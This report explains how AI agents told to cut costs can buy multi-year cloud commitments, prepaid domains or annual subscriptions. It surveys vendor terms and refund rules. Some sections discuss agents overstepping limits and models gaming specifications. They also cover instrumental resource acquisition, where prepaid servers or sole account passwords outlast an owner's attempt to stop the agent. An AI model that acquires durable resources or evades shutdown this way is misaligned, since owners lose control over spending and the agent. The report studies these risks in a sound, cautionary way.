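# Prepayment discounts and long commitments bought by cost-minimizing AI agents

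## Why would an agent told to save money buy a long commitment?

Companies that rent out computing capacity, register domain names or sell software usually charge less to a customer who makes a commitment, which is a binding promise to pay for a fixed term, often one or three years, whether or not the customer uses the service. Customers without a commitment pay the ordinary, on-demand price for what they use, as they use it. Finance and engineering staff have mostly been the ones to weigh such offers, but an AI agent (an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools) can now do it if one of its tools spends money. In *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note for the International Monetary Fund, Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) describe systems that interpret an objective, plan the steps and deal with digital services with little human intervention. They say adoption in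 payments is at an early stage.

An agent told only to save its owner money can leave behind bills that run for years after the work is over. (The owner is the person or organisation whose money the agent spends, and who may stop it.) A carelessly worded instruction is enough to cause this, even if the agent has no wish for power.

### An eight-month project

Suppose a service is billed monthly at $1,000 on demand, $700 with a one-year commitment or $500 with a three-year commitment, and the project that needs it ends after eight months. These prices are illustrative, but Amazon Web Services' *Savings Plans FAQs* list savings of up to 72%.

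| Plan | Monthly price | Payments through month 8 | Payments still due | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On demand | $1,000 | $8,000 | $0 | $8,000 |
| One-year commitment | $700 | $5,600 | $2,800 | $8,400 |
| Three-year commitment | $500 | $4,000 | $14,000 | $18,000 |

An agent told to get the lowest monthly bill picks the three-year plan because its $500 monthly price is the lowest of the three, even though the plan costs more than twice as much in total as either alternative. The mistake is hard to notice during the project because each of the eight monthly bills is $500 lower than the on-demand price. On the day the project ends, the plan still appears to have saved $4,000, because the loss is entirely in payments that are not yet due.

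A cloud provider never knows exactly how many servers it will need, so it builds a premium for that risk into the on-demand price, according to the FinOps Foundation's *Commitment Discounts Overview*, a guide from an industry body for people who manage cloud spending. A customer who commits gives the provider guaranteed income and gets the premium back as a discount. The guide describes commitment discounts as a way for companies to make money from what they know about their own future. The agent in the example had no information about the project's future, or did not use what it had, and bought the commitment anyway.

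### Three ways to word the instruction

An owner who wants savings might tell an agent to "get the lowest monthly bill" or to "get the lowest unit price", where the unit is an hour or a month of capacity. Both instructions lead to the three-year plan in the example, but with a real price list they can lead to different purchases. AWS sells most of its plans with no upfront payment, with at least half of the commitment paid upfront, or with all of it paid upfront, and the last option has the lowest price. Paying for some or all of the term at the start is a prepayment. Commitments do not always require one, and the plans in the example do not. An agent seeking the lowest unit price has a reason to prepay for the three-year commitment, while an agent seeking the lowest monthly bill may well avoid the large first charge.

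A unit price can be misleading because the seller quotes it per unit promised, not per unit used. In an example from Microsoft's *Azure Purchasing Models*, a customer who commits to ten virtual machines, which are rented slices of a physical server, pays for ten in every hour of the term, however many are running. For the eight-month project, the $500 plan costs $2,250 per month of actual use. People who manage cloud budgets have a separate measure for this problem, the Effective Savings Rate, which the FinOps Foundation's *How to Calculate Effective Savings Rate (ESR)* treats as the return on investment of the discount. That return is negative for the eight-month project, because the owner pays $10,000 more than on demand.

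Most owners who tell an agent to save money probably mean "Get the lowest expected total cost." To follow that instruction, the agent adds up everything the owner would have to pay under each plan, for each way the project might go, and weights the sums by how likely each outcome is. If the project is certain to end after eight months, the on-demand plan is cheapest by $400. But if there is an 80% chance that the project runs for the full three years and a 20% chance that it stops after eight months, the expected totals are $30,400 on demand, $21,840 for one-year commitments renewed as needed, and $18,000 for the three-year commitment. In that case, the three-year commitment is the right purchase.

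So an agent given this wording has to know how long the need will last, which the other two wordings don't require. It may have no good source for that. AWS's purchase recommendations are based on the last 7, 30 or 60 days of use, and AWS's *Understanding your recommendation calculations* states that they do not forecast use. Seven months into an eight-month project, the last 60 days look like steady demand. An agent that relied on the recommendation could have the right objective and still commit its owner to years of payments for a service needed for only one more month.

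### Do real agents behave like this?

Experiments on related tasks suggest that the example is plausible. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) reports more than 80,000 trials in which 17 language models chose between products. When the products had equal ratings, the models chose mainly on price, and their choices were nearly deterministic. Price also affected the choices of people in the comparison group, but only by about nine percentage points.

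Less visible costs seem to influence agents less. *RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had language-model agents run a simulated supermarket for up to 180 days. The agents could read each supplier's price directly but had to infer quality from returns and customer reviews. They relied on price and gave too little weight to returns and long-term profit. The analogy to contracts is loose, because a contract's length is usually written somewhere in the offer. Still, "$500 a month" is the kind of figure these agents notice first.

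The best evidence that wording matters comes from *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026). The study had sixteen models act as shopping agents and showed each one a candidate product with details such as its price and return policy. It varied only the owner's standing instruction, across five versions. The most cautious told the agent to ask if there was any doubt, and the most permissive began "Just buy the best match and take care of it yourself". On final-sale clothing, the models held back 92% of the time under the most cautious instruction and 17% under the most permissive. For non-refundable hotel rooms, the rate fell from 81% to 10%. Fifteen human judges saw the same cases, and nearly all of them wanted the agent to confirm before buying final-sale items. Models might be more careful with a three-year contract than with clothing, but these purchases were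 also irreversible, and a sentence of instruction was enough to change what most of the models did.

In the same experiment, the shoppers had a stated spending limit. Under the neutral and permissive wordings, the models bought 91% to 99% of the time whether the item cost 12% or 90% of the limit, but almost never when it cost 120%. If agents treat a monthly limit the same way, it could lead them to buy the most expensive plan for the eight-month project. A cap of $600 a month rules out the on-demand and one-year plans and leaves only the one that costs $18,000 in total. A cap of $9,000 on the total rules out that plan and allows the other two.

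Owners often give agents no limit or end date. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five widely used coding-agent set-ups on 69 families of infrastructure tasks, with instructions that left out some of what the agent needed to know. As the instructions got vaguer, the safe action stayed the same, but the agents overstepped in systematic ways, for instance by acting on the wrong target. "Cut our server costs" is similarly vague, though the tests did not include purchases.

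An agent that buys the three-year plan to lower the monthly bill may just be following the owner's instruction as written. It doesn't have to be looking for loopholes, though models do that too. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model could score well through actions the designers did not intend, and every model they tested did so at a non-negligible rate in most of them.

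### What the purchase leaves behind

Agents normally spend revocable funds, which the owner can withdraw at any time, for example by freezing a card or setting a budget to zero. A long commitment removes this protection. It can turn revocable funds into a durable resource, meaning one that stays usable, or keeps costing money, after the owner has withdrawn the funds that bought it.

The owner may be left with only a debt. In the example, the owner owes another 28 payments of $500 for a service that nobody needs. AWS's *Understanding unexpected charges* says that customers who close their account while a Savings Plan or a reserved server is still in force will be billed until the term ends.

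The purchase may also leave the owner in control of a resource. If another team can take over the service for the remaining 28 months, and would otherwise have paid the on-demand price, the owner saves $14,000 on that team's bills and the three-year plan proves a bargain. Similarly, the owner may not need a domain name in its account, but it still decides what happens to the name.

The timing of payments matters when the agent can still use the resource, for example if its own software runs on the server it rented or if it holds the only password to an account it opened. If the owner freezes the card on a monthly plan, the seller will probably cut off the service at some point, and the owner still owes the money. If the agent prepaid the whole term, freezing the card doesn't stop the service, because the seller already has its money and the server can run until the term ends. Prepayment therefore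 leaves the owner with less debt but also makes the agent's access to the resource more secure.

A single purchase can leave all of these at once, but it can also leave less than it appears to. AWS's Savings Plans, for instance, lower the rate on what the customer uses but do not reserve capacity, so an agent that bought one would not have secured a machine to run on.

### Two reasons for the same purchase

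People who study AI risk worry about the agent that can still use what it bought, because of instrumental convergence. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, explains this roughly as the claim that certain goals are useful for achieving a very wide range of further goals. One such goal is staying in operation, since an agent that no longer runs cannot finish anything. Another is acquiring resources. A server with three years left on its contract serves both goals to some extent.

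An agent might buy a three-year plan for either of two reasons, and the invoice would be the same for both. In ordinary saving, the agent buys the plan only because it expects the plan to lower the owner's cost. In instrumental acquisition, it wants the resource beyond what the task needs, because the resource will help it keep operating or reach later goals.

A purchase that turns out badly for the owner and well for the agent does not by itself show that the agent made it for the second reason. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that something would help an agent reach its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue it. Money would help him with many of his own goals, he writes, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it. Similarly, a long server contract might be useful to nearly any agent, but that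 alone is little evidence of why this agent signed one. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) makes a related argument that a high score on InstrumentalEval, a benchmark that scores models' answers for signs of instrumentally convergent behaviour, does not establish that the model holds the corresponding goal.

The instruction to get the lowest monthly bill fully explains why the agent bought a three-year contract for the eight-month project. This doesn't prove the agent had no hidden motive, but an owner who finds such a contract should probably reread the instruction before suspecting the agent.

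### Why it matters for stopping an agent

An owner who stops an agent presumably wants the spending to stop too, and doesn't want anything the agent set up to keep running unattended. A long commitment can leave the owner still owing money, or leave a prepaid server running, whatever the agent's reason for buying it.

The commitment also changes how much the owner saves by turning the service off. Each month off saves $1,000 under the on-demand plan but nothing under the three-year plan, because the $500 is due either way. An owner unsure whether to shut the agent down could therefore leave the server on for the next 28 months at no extra cost.

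## How do cloud commitment discounts work, and can they be undone?

When the eight-month project ends, its owner still owes 28 payments of $500. How many the owner has to make depends on the seller and the product the agent bought. Under Microsoft's current rules for one product, the owner could avoid all 28, while Google would normally collect every one.

### Promising a machine or promising an amount of money

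AWS sells two main types of commitment. A Reserved Instance is a promise to pay for a particular kind of virtual machine. A Savings Plan is a promise to spend a set amount of money every hour.

AWS's *Reserved Instances for Amazon EC2 overview* describes a Reserved Instance as a billing discount on machines that the customer runs in the ordinary way on EC2, Amazon's machine rental service. Despite the name, the buyer doesn't get a particular machine. The discount applies only to machines that match the reservation in type, region, operating system and whether the hardware is shared with other customers. If nothing matches, the customer gets no discount and still pays for the reservation.

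AWS calculates the discount separately for every hour. *How billing works with Reserved Instances* gives the example of a customer with one reservation and four matching machines. If all four run for a full hour, the reservation covers one and the customer pays the on-demand price for the other three. If each runs for 15 minutes, together they use one machine-hour and the reservation covers all of it. If none runs, the customer still pays for the hour.

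With a Savings Plan, the customer commits to spending a certain dollar amount, and AWS uses a second, discounted price list to calculate how much of that commitment each machine uses up. In an example from AWS's *Understanding how Savings Plans apply to your usage*, one hour of a customer's use would cost $59.10 on demand and $47.13 at the discounted rates.

- If the customer promised $50 an hour, the plan covers everything. The hour costs $50, which is $9.10 less than on demand, and the unused $2.87 lapses.
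- If the customer promised $2 an hour, AWS applies the $2 where the discount is deepest and charges the on-demand price for everything else. The hour costs $58.24, a saving of 86 cents.

The larger commitment saves more, but only while the usage continues. If the first customer halved all its usage, the remainder would cost $29.55 an hour on demand, but the customer would still pay $50 an hour for the plan.

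Usage above the commitment in some hours doesn't offset unused commitment in others. Google Cloud warns customers with the example of a commitment to ten virtual processors. A customer who runs 20 for the first half of the month and none for the second has used the monthly total it committed to. But it pays the on-demand price for the extra ten in the first half and still pays for ten idle ones in the second. An agent that checked only monthly totals would wrongly conclude that the commitment matched the customer's usage.

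### How large the discounts are

AWS gives its biggest discounts for narrow commitments. It advertises savings of up to 72% on EC2 Instance Savings Plans, which cover one family of machines in one region, and up to 66% on Compute Savings Plans, which cover EC2 machines of any family in any region and two services that run code without the customer renting a machine. The maximum is 64% on plans for SageMaker, Amazon's machine-learning service, and 35% on plans for databases. Reserved Instances have the same top rates as the two EC2 plans, 72% for the Standard class and 66% for the Convertible class, which the customer can exchange.

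At these maximum rates, the broad plan costs 34 cents for each dollar of on-demand use and the narrow one costs 28 cents. The extra six cents may be worth paying to be able to move the commitment to other work, but an agent told to get the lowest unit price would choose the narrow plan.

Most of these products have a term of one or three years, with a bigger discount for three years. For most, the buyer can also choose to pay all, part or none of the price upfront. The exception is Database Savings Plans, which have a one-year term and no upfront payment.

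According to AWS re:Post's *AWS Reserved Instances and Savings Plans*, AWS's Cost Optimization Hub typically favours three-year commitments paid fully upfront, the longest and most heavily prepaid option, though customers can change that preference. Yet the same guide advises starting with one-year terms and avoiding commitments for projects shorter than the term. An agent that accepted the default suggestion for the eight-month project would be going against AWS's own advice.

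### Nothing upfront, but the whole term to pay

A plan with no upfront payment is a binding commitment, though it can look like a subscription that the owner is free to drop. AWS describes a No Upfront Reserved Instance as a contractual obligation to pay every month for the entire term, and it sells them only to customers with a successful billing history, which is in effect a credit check. At $1 an hour, a three-year reservation costs $26,280 over its 1,095 days but nothing on the day of purchase, so a limit on what the agent may spend that day would not stop it.

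Closing the account doesn't cancel the commitment, and for a company with several accounts it can make things worse. AWS sends the remaining bills to the account that pays for the group. After 90 days, AWS permanently deletes the closed account, and the company's other accounts lose the discount too, even though the company is still paying for it.

Customers can also queue a Reserved Instance purchase up to three years ahead. The term could therefore begin long after the owner has shut down the agent that ordered it, unless someone finds and cancels the order first.

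### Getting out of an AWS commitment

AWS began accepting returns of Savings Plans on 20 March 2024, as Storment, Ochs and Gregorio (2024) reported in *AWS Updates Savings Plans, Compute Optimizer, and Tagging*. AWS's *Returning a purchased Savings Plan* requires the customer to return the plan within seven days of purchase and in the same calendar month, and the commitment can't exceed $100 an hour. AWS's *Quotas and restrictions* adds a limit of ten returns a year for each management account, the account at the head of a company's group. A customer who meets all these conditions gets any upfront payment back in full.

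A customer can return a plan only if it commits them to $100 an hour or less, but over the 26,280 hours in three years that can still amount to $2,628,000. A plan at $101 an hour, or about $2.65 million in total, can't be returned. The limit applies to each plan separately, so an agent that knew the rule and wanted to commit $1,000 an hour could make the purchase much safer at no cost by buying ten $100 plans, all of which it could return.

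A plan can be returned only in the calendar month it was bought, so one bought at noon UTC on 30 June can be returned for only twelve hours. An owner who waits for the month's final bill will always be too late, because the right to return expires before that bill is issued. Software can also request a return, so an agent with the right permission could undo its own purchase, but a person or program has to check the purchase within days.

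AWS doesn't accept returns of Reserved Instances, but it does let customers sell some of them to each other. AWS's *Sell Reserved Instances for Amazon EC2 in the Reserved Instance Marketplace* sets out the conditions:

- Only Standard Reserved Instances for EC2 qualify, and not those that the customer bought with a volume discount.
- The customer must have held the reservation for at least 30 days, and at least a month of the term must remain.
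- The seller needs a bank with a US address.
- AWS keeps 12% of the sale price.
- Over its whole lifetime, an account can sell no more than $50,000 worth of reservations, and no more than 5,000 of them.

The seller sets a single upfront price, which can be as low as $0, and stops owing the recurring charges once the reservation sells. For a reservation with no upfront payment, ending those charges is probably most of the benefit. The owner of the eight-month project could list a Standard reservation with 28 months left, but would have to find a buyer, and AWS offers buyers the cheapest matching listing first. An agent may not be able to arrange the sale alone, because only the account's root user (its master login) can register as a seller.

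Exchanging a reservation is the weakest of these exits because it can change the machine but never reduces the commitment. According to AWS, a customer can exchange a Convertible Reserved Instance only for others of equal or greater value. Convertible reservations also can't be resold, which makes them harder to turn back into money than Standard ones, even though they sound more flexible.

Once the return window closes, the owner has no formal way out of a Savings Plan but can use it for something else. AWS applies a plan by default to every account in the customer's organisation, so another team's machines may use up the leftover commitment without anyone arranging it. This works best for the broad Compute plans and for large companies, because a small firm with one project has no other use for the surplus.

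### Refunds at Microsoft, and almost none at Google

Microsoft sells similar products for Azure, its cloud service, but the opposite type is the one buyers can get out of. They can cancel most reservations, which commit them to a type of machine or service. Microsoft's *Manage and monitor Azure savings plan for compute* rules out both cancellation and refunds for savings plans, which commit buyers to spending a set amount per hour.

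Microsoft's cancellation terms for reservations are generous for small buyers. It refunds the value of the remaining days, for up to $50,000 in cancelled commitments in any 12 months, and currently charges no fee. Microsoft says in its refund policy that it may charge a 12% fee in the future, but says on its product page for reservations that it will.

This reverses the result of the eight-month example: the three-year plan goes from by far the most expensive choice to the cheapest, if somebody remembers to cancel it. If the agent had bought an Azure reservation at those illustrative prices, the owner could cancel after month eight and avoid the remaining $14,000 in payments. The total cost would be $4,000, half the on-demand price, or $5,680 with a 12% fee on the cancelled amount. Forgetting to cancel would be expensive, because Microsoft's contract terms exclude refunds for reservations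 that are merely left unused.

The rule helps large buyers much less. Microsoft gives the example of a three-year reservation at $3,000 a month, or $108,000 in total. The customer can't cancel until it has paid $58,000, which takes 20 monthly payments. The $50,000 cap also applies to a whole billing profile or enterprise agreement, not to each purchase. Three agents in the same company could each cancel $14,000 in one year, leaving only $8,000 for a fourth.

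The refund may not be paid in cash, either. Some enterprise customers get credit that expires after 90 days. For customers who pay by invoice at pay-as-you-go rates, Microsoft keeps the money and applies it to a future reservation.

Microsoft also allows exchanges, without a penalty or an annual limit, as long as the new commitment is worth at least as much as what remains of the old one. In its example, a customer has made 18 payments on a three-year reservation at $100 a month and has $1,800 left to pay. The new term starts on the day of the exchange, so the customer could replace the remaining 18 payments of $100 with 36 payments of $50, if a suitable product existed. An agent told to lower the monthly bill would halve it with this exchange, but the owner would still owe $1,800 and would be committed for 18 months longer.

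Trading a reservation for a savings plan deserves more caution, because the customer gives up a commitment it could have cancelled for one it can't. Microsoft's *Self-service trade-in for Azure savings plans* requires the new plan to be worth at least the remaining commitment, as with an exchange. Finout, which sells cost-tracking software, reports in *Cloud Vendors Finally Agreed on Commitments. AI Vendors Didn't* (2026) that Microsoft is encouraging this trade for some older machines, and that AWS had stopped offering Reserved Instances for new machine families by 2024. If Finout is right, both companies are moving customers away from commitments that customers can resell or cancel. The newer plans partly make up for this because they are easier to reuse for other work.

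Google Cloud doesn't let customers cancel spending commitments, though it asks anyone who bought one by accident to contact billing support. Customers who commit to specific hardware must also pay for the full term, whether or not they use it. These hardware commitments offer discounts of up to 55% on most machine types and up to 70% on some. The more flexible spending commitments launched with discounts of 28% for one year and 46% for three, according to Google's announcement (Mowafy, *Flexible committed use discounts*).

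Google is unusual in letting customers extend a hardware commitment beyond the standard term. A three-year plan can run for just under six years at the same discount, so an agent that compared only unit prices would see no difference between the standard and extended terms. Commitments can also renew automatically. This setting is off by default, but once someone turns it on, the commitment renews for one or three years at a time until someone manually turns it off. If an agent turns on renewal and then stops running, the commitment will keep renewing and the customer will keep being billed unless someone else intervenes.

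### A lower price does not guarantee a machine

Most of these products only make machines cheaper. When demand is high, a customer with a discount can still find that none are free.

According to AWS, a Reserved Instance holds capacity only if the customer assigns it to a specific Availability Zone, one of several separate locations within a region. A reservation for the whole region gives only the discount. Microsoft gives Azure customers with reservations priority for capacity but doesn't guarantee it. Google Cloud sells guaranteed capacity as a separate product, called a reservation, and holds the capacity even while the customer's machines are off. Customers who also want the discount generally have to buy a commitment as well as a reservation. AWS also sells separate capacity reservations at the on-demand price, which a Savings Plan can lower.

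If the owner stops the agent, reserved capacity still keeps machines available to whoever controls the account, which a discount alone does not do.

### Commitments for AI capacity

Commitment discounts usually don't reserve hardware, but GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, are a partial exception. Google Cloud requires customers who make a hardware commitment for GPUs to reserve the same number, and doesn't let them delete or shrink those reservations during the term. The discount is up to 55% for most GPU types and up to 65% for some. A customer who makes a three-year commitment owes payments for the whole term, but also has scarce hardware reserved.

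A buyer who needs GPUs for a short time has other choices. In its 2026 list of options, Google Cloud offers reserved blocks of up to 90 days at up to 53% off. Customers who can wait for free capacity can get the same maximum discount on jobs of up to seven days. The deepest discount, up to 91%, is for Spot machines, which require no commitment but which Google can take back at any moment. If the work can be interrupted, an agent told to find the lowest unit price might therefore choose the option that is easiest for the buyer to stop.

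Companies that run AI models for others also sell provisioned throughput, which is a fixed amount of a model's processing capacity. Finout lists terms of one or six months at AWS, one week to a year at Google, and up to a year at Microsoft, where the saving can reach 70%. These terms are short by cloud standards, but the commitment is usually to one model. The customer pays whether or not it uses the capacity, so an owner who switched to a better model halfway through the term would pay for both until it ended.

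Google added a broader commitment in August 2026, according to FinOps Weekly's *GCP Updates 2026-08-27* (2026). Under Google Cloud's *Flexible Savings Plans*, a customer commits to spending a set amount each month on Google's generative AI products and gets 10% off for a one-year term or 20% off for a three-year term. Because the commitment is monthly, a busy week can offset a quiet one, which the hourly plans don't allow. But the customer can't cancel or change the plan. The 20% discount is also small for a three-year commitment, since the same term can bring 70% off some ordinary machines.

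OpenAI launched its own version, Guaranteed Capacity, in May 2026. Customers commit to annual spending for one to three years and can use it across OpenAI's products, so they are not tied to one model. OpenAI promises them "guaranteed access to shared capacity" rather than particular machines. Eligible companies can request more than a billion tokens (the fragments of text that models process) per minute, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will now let your company pay to ensure 'guaranteed capacity'*. Quartz (2026) reported that longer commitments bring steeper discounts, but OpenAI's description ties the discount to the annual amount. Customers lose any committed spending they don't use, according to Finout.

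### The main terms side by side

The discounts below are the advertised maximums. The figure for Azure reservations comes from Bechtle, a reseller.

| Seller and product | Term | Discount | Payment | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Savings Plans (EC2 Instance, Compute, SageMaker) | 1 or 3 years | 72%, 66%, 64% | None, at least half or all upfront | Return within 7 days and the same month, up to $100 an hour |
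| AWS Database Savings Plans | 1 year | 35% | Monthly | Same return rule |
| AWS Standard Reserved Instances | 1 or 3 years | 72% | None, part or all upfront | Resale after 30 days, up to $50,000 over the account's lifetime |
| AWS Convertible Reserved Instances | 1 or 3 years | 66% | None, part or all upfront | Exchange for equal or greater value |
| Microsoft Azure reservations | 1 or 3 years | 72% | Upfront or monthly | Refund of up to $50,000 in 12 months, or exchange |
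| Microsoft Azure savings plans | 1 or 3 years | Varies | Upfront or monthly | None |
| Google Cloud hardware commitments | 1 or 3 years, extendable to just under 6 | 70% (GPUs 65%) | Monthly | None; payable to the end of the term |
| Google Cloud Flexible Savings Plans for AI | 1 or 3 years | 10% or 20% | Monthly | None, though support may help with mistakes |
| OpenAI Guaranteed Capacity | 1 to 3 years | Rises with the commitment | Annual spending commitment | Unused spending is lost |

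## How do multi-year domains and annual subscriptions differ from cloud commitments?

Most cloud commitments leave the owner with payments still to make, whereas a ten-year domain registration is paid in full at the start. The domain buyer usually gets protection from price rises rather than a discount. Annual software subscriptions are discounted, often by about a sixth. The loss from stopping one early depends on whether the owner paid upfront or is billed monthly with a termination fee.

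### Who sells a domain name

A registry maintains the database of all names with a particular ending, and Verisign is the registry for .com. Registrars such as GoDaddy and Namecheap sell the names to the public. The customer who holds the rights to a name is the registrant (ICANN, *The Domain Name Registration Process*, 2023). ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the naming system, has contracts with registries and registrars.

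ICANN's *COM Registry Agreement* (2024) caps the wholesale fee that Verisign charges registrars for each .com name. The contract that registrars sign, which is on ICANN's *Accredited Registrars* page, sets no limit on the retail prices they charge the public.

Many registrars charge less for the first year than for renewals. In May 2026 GoDaddy charged $4.99 for the first year of a .com name, less than half the wholesale fee at the time. DomainOffer's *GoDaddy .COM Promo Codes & Domain Pricing* (2026), which compares 149 registrars, ranked GoDaddy second for the first year, 86th for three years and 122nd for renewals. An agent that compared only first-year prices could choose GoDaddy and then pay more to renew than it would at most other registrars.

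Some promotions also require a long term. DealNews listed a GoDaddy offer of a .co domain for one cent in the first year. The customer had to buy three years and pay $51.99 for each of the other two, for a total of $103.99.

### A discount or a fixed price?

Verisign gives no discount on longer .com registrations. The registry contract sets the fee per year, so ten years cost ten times as much as one. But Verisign must let customers buy up to the ten-year maximum at the price on the day of purchase. Any discount on the current price has to come from the registrar, and some registrars offer one. Tiger Technologies' *Domain Name Registration* page, for example, lists a yearly price that depends on how many years the customer buys.

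The value of the fixed price depends on future rises. Verisign (2026) raised its fee from $10.26 to $10.97 on 1 November 2026. Its contract allows a 7% rise in each of the last four years of every six-year period, and the current period ends in October 2030. If Verisign raises the fee by the maximum each time, it will reach $13.42 by then, according to Domain Name Wire's *VeriSign announces price increase* (2026). The fee would then stay the same for two years before the next four rises.

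An owner who needs a .com name from December 2026 could buy ten years at once for $109.70 at the wholesale price. The table shows what the owner would pay by renewing every December instead, if Verisign made every 7% increase it was allowed and the contract's pricing terms didn't change.

| December | Fee for one year | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $10.97 | $10.97 |
| 2027 | $11.73 | $22.70 |
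| 2028 | $12.55 | $35.25 |
| 2029 | $13.42 | $48.67 |
| 2030 | $13.42 | $62.09 |
| 2031 | $13.42 | $75.51 |
| 2032 | $14.35 | $89.86 |
| 2033 | $15.35 | $105.21 |
| 2034 | $16.42 | $121.63 |
| 2035 | $17.56 | $139.19 |

Over the full ten years, the long registration saves $29.49, or 21%. But an owner who gives the name up within eight years would have paid less by renewing annually. And if Verisign never raised the fee again, the ten-year purchase would save nothing. (The contract also allows rises in other years to cover certain exceptional costs, so the saving could be a little larger.)

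Even an owner who expects to keep the name has little reason to buy all ten years on the first day. Verisign must give six months' notice of a price rise, and customers can extend at the old price until it takes effect. The next rise can't come before 26 October 2027. The owner could buy one year now and add nine more the week before the rise, for the same total of $109.70. By then, the owner would have ten more months of information about whether the name was needed. If the project lasted only eight months, the owner would not extend.

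ICANN has often given a similar answer to complaints about price rises. Domain Name Wire objects that registries notify registrars of an increase, but the registrant may never hear about it. An agent could watch for announcements while it is running. For example, *net prices going up* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Verisign's fee for .net names will rise from $10.91 to $12.00 on 1 March 2027. An owner who is sure to keep a .net name can save $1.09 at wholesale for each year added before that date.

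### Can the buyer get a refund?

If a registrar deletes a new .com name within five days, Verisign credits the fee to the registrar, which decides whether to pass any of it on to the customer. Namecheap's *What is your money-back policy?* offers domain refunds within 120 hours of registration, except for premium names. GoDaddy's *Refund Policy* lists dozens of domain endings, including .de, .fr and .eu, for which a new registration is never refundable.

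After five days, an owner with nine unwanted years on a .com name has no claim on the registry and has to ask the registrar. An owner who deletes the name could lose both the money and the name. A deleted name normally goes through a 30-day period in which the owner can restore it, then another five days before anyone can register it, according to ICANN's *FAQs for Registrants* (2018). Keeping the name until it expires is usually better.

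At the end of the term, the registry automatically renews a .com name for a year and gives the registrar 45 days to reverse this. If the customer hasn't agreed to renew after a second reminder, the registrar must normally cancel the registration within those 45 days. But many customers agree in advance by leaving automatic renewal on. Under GoDaddy's *API Domain Purchase Agreement*, which covers names that customers buy through software, automatic renewal is on unless the customer disables it. As with Google Cloud's commitments, the renewals could continue after the agent stops.

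Refunds can also depend on how a domain is renewed. Under the terms for its former domain business, Google typically allowed 30 days to request a refund of an automatic renewal but gave no refund for a manual one. An agent that manually renewed a domain early to lock in the price would have given up the refund right that came with automatic renewal.

### What the owner has after paying

A prepaid domain is a durable resource that remains even if the card is frozen. It can last longer than any of the cloud commitments, the longest of which run for just under six years.

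Besides a domain name, a website needs a server and DNS hosting, the service that directs visitors from the name to the server. ICANN's *Domain Name Industry* describes both as separate services, although many registrars include DNS hosting with the name. If the owner stops paying for the server, the site will go offline while the name stays registered.

In practice, whoever can log in to the registrar account controls the domain name and can point it to a different server or let it lapse. ICANN's *2013 Registrar Accreditation Agreement* (2013) defines an "account holder" as whoever pays for a name or controls its management without being the registrant. The registrant has to be a person or a legal entity, so an AI agent can't register a name to itself, but it could hold the only password to the account. That control matters most if the agent could use the name to keep operating.

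An owner in that position has some protection, because a registrant can't move a newly registered .com name to another registrar for 60 days, which gives the owner time to find the name. The registrar can also suspend or cancel a name if the registrant gives false contact details, or doesn't answer questions about them for more than 15 days. Paying for ten years doesn't remove these obligations, so a name registered under an invented person's details could be suspended or cancelled before it expires.

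### Twelve months for the price of ten

Software companies often advertise an annual plan as "two months free", meaning that the customer gets 12 months for the price of 10, a discount of 16.7%.

Suppose a program costs $60 a month or $600 a year, and the annual plan is not refundable. The break-even point, where the two plans cost the same, is $600 divided by $60, or ten months. For the eight-month project, the monthly plan costs $480 and the annual plan costs $600.

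Often the owner doesn't know when the need will end and can only estimate how likely it is to end in any given month. This is the stopping chance. If it is the same every month, call it *q*. The customer always pays for the first month, pays for the second with probability 1 − *q*, for the third with probability (1 − *q*)², and so on. The expected number of monthly payments in a year is:

1 + (1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)² + … + (1 − *q*)¹¹ = [1 − (1 − *q*)¹²] / *q*

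The annual plan costs as much as ten monthly payments, so it is cheaper only if the expected number of monthly payments over the year is above ten. That requires the chance of stopping to be below about 3.4% a month. At 2%, the monthly plan has an expected cost of $646, so the annual plan saves $46. At 5%, the monthly plan's expected cost is $552, so the annual plan costs $48 more.

A 3.4% chance of stopping each month adds up to about a one-in-three chance of stopping within the year. At that rate, the one-year and monthly plans would cost the same, even though the average subscription lasts about 29 months. An agent could easily mistake that average for a reason to buy the one-year plan. A few very long subscriptions pull the average up, but the first-year discount is worth no more to someone who stays for five years than to someone who stays for one.

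### An annual plan with monthly bills

Some companies sell a one-year commitment, bill it monthly, and charge a fee for leaving early. Adobe calls its version "annual, paid monthly". Customers who cancel in the first year, after a 14-day grace period, pay up to 50% of the remaining balance, according to Digital Camera World's *Adobe’s cancellation policy just cost it $150 million* (2026).

Here is how a 50% fee would work if the same $600 annual plan were also available in monthly payments of $50:

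| Owner stops after | Monthly plan | Annual, paid upfront | Annual, billed monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $180 | $600 | $375 |
| 8 months | $480 | $600 | $500 |
| 10 months | $600 | $600 | $550 |
| 12 months | $720 | $600 | $600 |

With the fee, the annual plan is cheaper than the monthly plan from the ninth month. The monthly chance of stopping at which the two plans cost the same rises to about 6.4%. At these prices, paying upfront is never cheaper than the plan with the fee. For the eight-month project, the plan with the fee would cost only $20 more than the monthly plan.

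A buyer who compares only the monthly prices, $50 and $60, may not notice the commitment. In June 2024, the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that Adobe had profited from this kind of confusion. In their complaint, the FTC and the Justice Department alleged that the plan was Adobe's default and most lucrative, and that Adobe clearly disclosed the fee, which could reach hundreds of dollars, only when customers tried to cancel.

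Adobe agreed in March 2026 to a $150 million settlement, half in civil penalties and half in free services, according to Subscription Insider's *Adobe Moves to Settle U.S. Case Over Subscription Fees and Cancellation Practices* (2026). Reuters' *Adobe pays $75 million to settle US lawsuit over termination fees* (2026) reported that the settlement needed court approval. Adobe denied wrongdoing. The Justice Department said Adobe would have to disclose its termination fee and how it is calculated before customers sign up, make cancelling easy, and remind customers before a free trial longer than seven days becomes a paid plan with a termination fee.

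Adobe could keep charging its early termination fee after the settlement. The terms then on its website, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Adobe Pays Early Termination Fee, or ‘Settlement’, in U.S. Lawsuit*, still set the fee at half the remaining commitment.

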